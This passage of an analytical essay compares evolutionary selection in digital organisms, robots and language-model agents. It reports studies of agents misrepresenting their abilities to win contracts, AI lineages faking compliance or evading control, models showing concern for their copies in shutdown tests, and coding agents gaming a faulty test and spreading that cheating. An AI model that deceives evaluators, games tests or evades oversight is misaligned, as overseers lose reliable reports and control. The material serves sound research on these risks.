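How wide that gap is depends on the prices. Suppose the customer pays P units for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and the agent still pays for its tokens. Using the averages from the final round, a careful agent and a silent one would earn

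careful: 0.94 × P − 443

silent: 0.10 × P − 160

The careful agent does better than the silent agent once P exceeds about 337, and makes a profit above about 471. Below 337, customers who refuse to pay for mistakes would still favour the silent agent, because it loses money more slowly. These figures compare only two average agents, and a market with such prices might produce a better prompt than either agent's. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing markets that price both accuracy and tokens.

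### Designers and customers who leave

In the token market, the customer pays 100 units for every answer, however bad, and never goes elsewhere. Real customers would leave a service that is wrong 90% of the time if they could check its answers, so the experiment is closest to services whose quality is hard to judge. To isolate selection, Pilgrim and colleagues also left out price-setting, advertising and trade between agents. They describe their design as close to an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with money as the score.

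Letting agents compete for customers could make things better or worse. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment by Zonghao Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions between rounds. Customers could choose among the agents but had to rely on what the agents told them. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, and this won them more contracts.

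The second missing part is a designer who understands the problem. A developer who read the "silent calculator" prompts would probably see within minutes what had gone wrong, and could give the agents a calculator. They would then answer correctly in very few tokens, and the conflict between using few tokens and being accurate would largely disappear. Rewording prompts could never achieve this, because the agents' only tool was for submitting answers.

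Designers can therefore separate two traits that selection alone cannot. In Tierra and Polyworld, people design the world, but nobody redesigns the inhabitants during a run. Their results may therefore overstate how long a harmful trait would last in an AI population whose developers can see it and want to remove it.

But developers also respond to prices. If a company closely tracks the cost of its agents but hardly tracks their errors, its designers will look for savings, and some of those savings may cause errors that nobody measures. Designers can fix only the problems they know about, so these errors may persist.

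### When AI systems design their successors

AI systems increasingly do part of the designers' work. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) adapts the mathematics of natural selection to a world in which AI systems design their descendants and people decide how much computing power each lineage receives.

In the standard biological model, each type of organism has a fitness, f, and mutation turns some offspring into other types. Without mutation, average fitness can never fall, which is one version of a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher:

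rise in average fitness = variance of fitness / average fitness

Suppose half of a population leaves one offspring each and the other half leaves two. The average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so average fitness rises by 0.25 / 1.5, or about 0.17, in the next generation. Mutation usually lowers average fitness, because most mutations are harmful.

Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. In Harris's model, each program instead has fixed probabilities of designing particular successors. The programs form a branching tree, and evolution never returns to an earlier one. People control the programs' fitness by allocating computing power, but they don't control which successors a program designs.

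Fitness does not have to rise in this model. If every program designs only one successor, and each successor is worse than the last, people have nothing better to select. A program's long-run success depends on the average growth of its line, which Harris calls the lineage exponent, rather than on its own fitness. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After three generations, A's line has grown by a factor of 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 and B's by a factor of 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. From then on, B's line doubles every generation while A's stays the same size.

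Harris needs two assumptions to show that fitness will reach the highest attainable value. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some minimum chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy that keeps reproducing itself unchanged. Harris calls the second condition η-locking. It allows a good design to survive without constant redesign, and its line eventually outgrows lines with lower fitness. The condition seems realistic for software, which is easy to copy exactly, provided that people keep paying to run old designs.

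Reaching maximum fitness is good for people only if fitness reflects what they need. Suppose evaluators give an AI system up to 10 points for real ability, and a system that fools them gains 3 more. A deceptive system with 9 points for ability scores 12 and beats an honest system with 10. A system that is both fully capable and deceptive gets the highest score, 13. Harris proves that selection favours both traits when deception adds to fitness in this way, and suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement.

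An objective test protects against persuasion, but it can still measure the wrong thing. In the arithmetic market, agents were charged by token count, an objective measure that no agent could dispute, yet the charge ruined their accuracy.

In Harris's theory, people control how much computing power AI systems get but not how those systems design their successors. The theory leaves out communication between AI systems, and it doesn't let them change how they design successors after watching people or competitors. Both omissions would matter in practice. For example, an AI system that learned how people allocate computing power could design its successors to attract more of it.

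### Selection for usefulness, and what happens when people stop being needed

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that AI won't become selfish because it has never had to survive on its own. People keep the technologies that satisfy them, so AI tends to be submissive and to flatter its users. Heylighen worries that a chatbot will confirm someone's delusions, not that it will seek power. The argument fits how most people choose chatbots today, but it depends on people continuing to make the choice. Heylighen also treats pleasing users as nearly the same as being useful to them, but in the token market an agent can succeed without being useful at all.

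In a November 2026 model, Lo and Zhao ask what would happen if AI systems competed to reproduce while still relying on people for repairs. An AI lineage can use each unit of computing power to copy itself or to help people. Helping takes a fraction c of the resources that would have gone into copies. In each generation, a shock such as a failure in shared infrastructure hits the whole lineage at once with probability p. People then restore some of its copies and try to choose those that have helped them.

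Helping works like insurance because it slows growth in normal times but saves part of the lineage after a shock. If people always identify the helpful copies correctly and the lineage can't repair itself, selection favours devoting a share p / c of its activity to helping, which is 20% when p is 0.02 and c is 0.1. The share falls to about 8% if people are right only 90% of the time, and to zero if they are right less than about 85.5% of the time. Even with perfect identification, it is also zero if the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can.

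The numbers depend on unmeasured assumptions, and the model reduces human welfare to whether a copy helps or not. Its more general result is that AI systems don't become helpful simply because they need people. If help benefits everyone and people restore all lineages equally, unhelpful lineages gain as much as helpful ones without giving anything up. Selection favours helping only if people can tell which lineages helped and act on it.

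Lo and Zhao find that when people judge imperfectly, weak penalties fail to discourage unhelpful behaviour, while very strong ones can make faking compliance or evading control more advantageous than helping. A population that has become helpful under control gradually loses its helpfulness after the restrictions end, unless people keep rewarding it.

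## Cooperation and cheating in both kinds of model

Selection also acts on how agents treat each other. Researchers have used both digital organisms and neural agents to study when it favours helping, so the two can be compared directly. An answer that holds in both is less likely to depend on whether the genome is a program or a network.

According to *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, cooperation raises the fitness of both the helper and the recipient, while altruism raises the recipient's fitness but lowers the helper's. Altruism is harder to explain because a gene for it seems to reduce its own chance of being copied.

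### Hamilton's rule

The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 how altruism can spread anyway. If the recipient carries the same gene as the helper, the gene can gain more through the recipient than it loses through the helper. Altruism spreads when

r × b > c

where c is the fitness the helper gives up, b is the fitness the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Suppose an act costs the helper 1 and gives the recipient 3. At a relatedness of 0.25, r × b is 0.75, which is less than the cost, so the behaviour declines. At 0.5 it is 1.5, so the behaviour spreads. The tipping point is a relatedness of one third.

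Relatedness here means similarity beyond the population's average. A standard way to calculate it is

r = (q − a) / (1 − a)

where q is the probability that the recipient carries the helper's variant, and a is the probability that a random member of the population does. Suppose half the population carries a variant for helping. If carriers help at random, q is also 0.5 and r is zero. If three-quarters of their help goes to other carriers, r is 0.5, and if all of it does, r is 1.

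*Kin Selection and Its Critics* (Birch and Okasha, 2015) distinguishes a general version of Hamilton's rule, which is always true, from simpler versions that require weak selection or other restrictive conditions. Simulations are useful mainly for testing whether the simpler versions hold when those conditions fail.

### Donations between programs in Avida

In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010) added instructions to Avida that let an organism donate energy to a neighbour. Energy lets an organism run its code faster. Each donation took 5 units from the giver and gave the recipient 50, and an organism could donate up to 100 times. The researchers ran 50 trials of each experiment in a world of 3,600 cells, starting from organisms that never donated. Unlike in most Avida experiments, organisms mated, so each offspring combined code from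 two parents.

When one of the new instructions donated energy only to parents and offspring, organisms evolved to use it almost 100 times each. An instruction that donated to a random neighbour was used less often than one that did nothing, so selection worked against indiscriminate giving, even though neighbours are often relatives because offspring start life near a parent. This may be because neighbours also compete for the same cells, so energy given to them may come at the expense of the giver's own offspring.

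The results stayed much the same with other costs and benefits, as long as the benefit was at least about three times the cost. This is reasonably close to the threshold from Hamilton's rule, which would require a benefit of more than twice the cost because a parent and its offspring share about half their genes in this set-up.

Clune and colleagues then let different ways of choosing recipients compete. An instruction that donated to neighbours whose code was at least 85% similar to the donor's beat an older one that donated to parents and offspring. Organisms used the similarity instruction about 90 times each and the older one fewer than ten times. The similarity instruction was more accurate at finding recipients with the gene for donating, because a parent or child may not have that gene.

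A "green beard" is a gene that produces a visible marker and helps only others with that marker, which should have made it the most accurate method. In Avida, an organism qualified for green-beard donations by making at least one itself, and selection did not favour this method. An organism that gave once received as much as one that gave fifty times, so giving never rose much above the minimum. When the researchers raised the minimum to 25, 50 or 100 donations, giving rose to about that level and stopped. Selection favoured green beards only when the minimum was 100, or when organisms donated solely to others that gave exactly as often as they did.

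Organisms that give the minimum needed to receive help are a mild form of cheater. Directing help by similarity works better against them because a cheater's close relatives are soon cheaters too, which leaves it no generous organisms to exploit. *Suicidal selection*, a study of Avida organisms that die for the benefit of their kin, explains that too broad a definition of kin lets cheaters collect the benefit, while too narrow a definition excludes mutants that do carry the gene for altruism.

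### Food-sharing robots

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, evolved neural networks for simulated robots. Eight robots at a time searched an arena for food items and pushed them to a white wall. Each robot's network had 33 connection weights, one per gene. Two of its outputs drove the wheels, and a third determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item or split it among the other seven, leaving none for itself.

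The researchers controlled relatedness by filling groups with clones. In a group with seven copies of one genome and one copy of another, the chance that two randomly chosen robots are clones is

(7 × 6) / (8 × 7) = 0.75

The experiment used five levels of relatedness, from 0 to 1, and five ratios of cost to benefit. For each of the 25 combinations, 20 separate populations of 200 groups evolved for 500 generations.

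Sharing became common whenever relatedness was greater than c / b and rare whenever it was smaller, as Hamilton's rule predicts. When the two were equal, about half of all items were shared on average, as at the start, but the proportion varied widely between populations, as it would under drift when neither behaviour has an advantage.

Simple versions of Hamilton's rule assume that mutations have small effects, but mutations in these robots often had larger ones. In one test, a single moderate mutation changed a robot's foraging performance by more than 25% in about 40% of cases. The rule still predicted when sharing would evolve.

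*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes a similar contrast. Robots paired with clones evolved to help each other often, but in all ten runs, robots paired with random partners evolved to help less than they would have by accident.

In both robot experiments, researchers decided which robots met. Waibel and colleagues also imposed fitness by scoring every robot and making its chance of reproducing proportional to its score.

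### Parents that feed their young

*Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, by Max Taylor-Davies and colleagues, involves neither scores nor assigned groups. Up to 2,500 neural agents live on a 100-by-100 grid, where they eat plants and reproduce without a mate. An agent can give the agent in front of it 20 units of energy, as much as a plant provides. It can see which nearby agents are infants and which are its own offspring.

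An offspring's network is almost identical to its parent's, so relatedness is close to 1 and feeding should evolve when it helps the child more than it harms the parent. The experiments increased the benefit of feeding by making infancy harder. In some runs infants got less energy from plants, and in others they often failed to eat or move. With 20 runs at each setting, agents fed others more, and favoured their own offspring more, where fed infants outlived unfed ones by a larger margin. That margin explained only about a quarter of the variation in the amount of feeding, measured on a logarithmic scale. It is also an imperfect measure of the benefit, because fed infants may live in better places anyway.

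The researchers then removed the agents' ability to recognise their offspring, which weakened the pattern. Placing newborns at random locations weakened it considerably more, so being born beside a parent mattered more than recognition did.

Calling this behaviour altruism is debatable, because a parent that keeps its child alive also raises its own fitness. The experiment is good evidence that parental care can evolve without a score, but weaker evidence about help between agents that are not parent and child.

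### Withholding information about food

If relatedness favours helping, unrelated competitors should keep useful information to themselves. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) tested this in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, using robots that could switch on a blue light. Ten robots at a time searched for food in an arena that also contained poison. They gained a point for each unit of time near food and lost a point for each unit near poison. Only eight could fit around the food, and some pushed others away. The researchers formed the 100 groups at random, so group members were no more closely related to each other than to robots in other groups.

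At first, the robots flashed at random. Over the generations they learned to find food and gathered around it, so their lights showed where it was. Other robots evolved to approach the blue light. The lights were most informative about the food's location at generation 16. Selection then favoured robots that stayed dark near food, because a light there attracted competitors. By the last ten of 500 generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near food.

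But 11.2% still did so more than half the time. As lights became less informative, robots responded to them less, so a robot lost little by lighting up near food. Selection for concealment weakened as concealment spread, and concealment never became complete.

These robots concealed food but did not send false signals. Their lights still weakly indicated where food was, because so many robots were near it. Tierra's cheaters did not send false signals either. They took over the processor as it passed between two social programs. In both systems, behaviour that was useful to others allowed some individuals to benefit without contributing. AI agents could face similar pressure if operators rewarded them individually for scarce jobs and kept only the high earners. Agents that didn't share discoveries would then spread, even if none intended to deceive.

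### How much the agreement is worth

| | Donating programs | Sharing robots | Feeding parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome | 100 instructions | 33 network weights | All the weights of a network |
| How help reaches relatives | An instruction selects them | Researchers group clones together | Offspring are visible and start nearby |
| Source of fitness | Competition for space | A score | An energy threshold |
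| Result | Giving to kin rises almost to the maximum | Sharing spreads when r exceeds c / b | Feeding increases with its benefit |

Hamilton's rule correctly predicts the direction of change for both programs and networks, whether fitness is imposed or implicit, so the result probably does not depend on the type of genome. However, the simulations are not fully independent evidence because they share several assumptions. In each, researchers supplied a ready-made helping action and set how much it transferred, offspring closely resembled their parents, and agents could help only those in their group or next to them. The robot experiments on sharing and on concealment also came from the same research group and used 33-gene networks.

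Some agreement with the rule was also close to guaranteed, because Waibel and colleagues set the relatedness, cost and benefit themselves and made the benefits simply add up. The algebra should work under those conditions. Their experiment shows that the rule can hold despite large mutations and complicated networks, but we can't learn from it what the three numbers are in an AI population. Winfield describes an earlier version of these robot experiments as an abstract model of social animals in general, not of any particular species.

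How parents are chosen may matter too. Lichocki, Floreano and Keller (2013), in *Selection methods regulate evolution of cooperation in digital evolution*, say that the method for turning performance into offspring is a key but often neglected part of such models. The arithmetic market copied only the top performers, as AI developers often do, but none of the three altruism experiments did.

### Generosity among language models of 2024

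*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) was an early study of cooperation among language-model agents over generations, and the models it used are now obsolete. Twelve agents played a donor game for 12 rounds. In each pair, one agent could give away some of its resources, and the other received twice that amount. The donor saw how generous its partner had been in the previous round and part of the history behind that decision. The six richest agents survived each generation, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

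No two agents met twice, so generosity could pay only through reputation. The basic condition for this resembles Hamilton's rule:

q × b > c

Here q is the probability that a donor knows its partner's reputation. If the benefit is twice the cost, q must be more than one half.

Vallinder and Hughes ran each model five times for ten generations. Cooperation grew in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It declined in all five with GPT-4o and rose only slightly with Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, agents donated 50% to 54% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. The researchers suspect that cooperation grows only if a population starts with a minimum level of generosity, though five runs are too few to confirm this.

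Selection may not have caused the increase. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Such a bias could raise or lower a population's generosity even if survival were random. In the best Claude run, selection favoured more generous agents in six of the ten generations, which could easily happen by chance. Vallinder and Hughes raised this possibility, and Pilgrim and colleagues later included a condition without selection in their market because the earlier design could not rule out that the bias alone was responsible.

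### When copies of a model count as relatives

Relatedness has to refer to whatever selection copies or removes. In the arithmetic market, that was the prompt, so two copies of a language model did not have a relatedness of 1 just because their weights were identical, and identical weights alone were no reason to expect them to help each other. If an agent there could spend 100 units to save another agent 300, doing so would help its prompt spread only if the other agent was sufficiently likely to have inherited the same prompt. Helping an agent with an unrelated prompt would help a competitor survive.

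Selection among agents that all run the same model can't make its weights more helpful. But suppose several developers' models compete, and each developer decides whether to keep its model based on total sales. A copy that gives up one sale so that another copy gains three then improves the model's chances of being kept. For traits in the weights, relatedness between those copies is effectively 1, because the model's success depends on both of them. Identical weights give copies a shared interest only when their combined success determines what gets copied.

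Human decisions can have a similar effect. Lo and Zhao derive a condition like Hamilton's rule for AI systems that help people, replacing relatedness with how accurately people reward the helpful systems. Designers can also create a shared interest directly. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) assign genotypes to learning agents and base each agent's rewards on the success of agents with the same genes.

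Whether selection would favour copies that help each other is a separate question from whether current models do so. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that a model's goals might concern only the copy that has them, in which case another copy's success would not matter to it. It also cites shutdown tests as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies.

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, propose a way to test why an agent helps a copy of itself. An agent that values the group should keep helping when the copy's reward conflicts with its own, while an agent that helps only because their goals match should stop. They add that current models behave considerably differently when a task is framed differently, so a result from one setting may not hold in another.

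Agents also have to identify their copies, and they may rely on poor evidence. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which some agents received false labels for their model family. The effect on cooperation came from the visible label rather than the actual model. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that telling models how similar they are to another agent can induce cooperation, although the effect varies greatly between models. When models judged similarity from another model's written reasoning, they consistently rated themselves as highly similar to that model.

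Such labels work like green beards but give weaker protection against cheating. Avida's software tested each newborn organism, and others could treat it as a green beard only if it donated. An AI agent that can write its own description could claim to belong to any family.

### Cheating that spreads by example

Selection takes generations to spread a trait, but language-model agents can also pick up behaviour from each other while they work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agents had instructions to report any task they couldn't complete and not to write code to fit the test. Some cheated anyway, for example by making their code return the wrong answer the test required.

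Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because Vaid did not randomly assign which agents saw a cheat, and some problems may be easier to cheat on than others. In a more controlled experiment with planted records, adding one accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%. The starting rate was probably high because agents knew that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That information alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat.

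Rejecting the cheats reduced copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. The results suggest that agents copy both because an accepted cheat acts as permission and because any cheat, accepted or not, shows them how to pass the test. The model also matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

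Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbours. With one planted cheater and no labels on the work, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. It reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

None of this required descent, since the model's weights stayed fixed and cheaters left no more copies than honest agents did. In Tierra, by contrast, a parasite's method spread as the parasite reproduced. A mutant that doubles every generation needs eight generations to produce 256 copies, whereas an agent in Vaid's networks could influence six others in one round. Hamilton's rule predicts which inherited behaviours spread through reproduction, so it does not apply to this influence between agents.

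The habit was also hard to pass on. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Selection could still act on cheating if operators copied whole memories from agents whose work passed the tests, or if developers trained new models on accepted work. Vaid did not test whether a cheat that enters a training set or a permanent shared memory has lasting effects.
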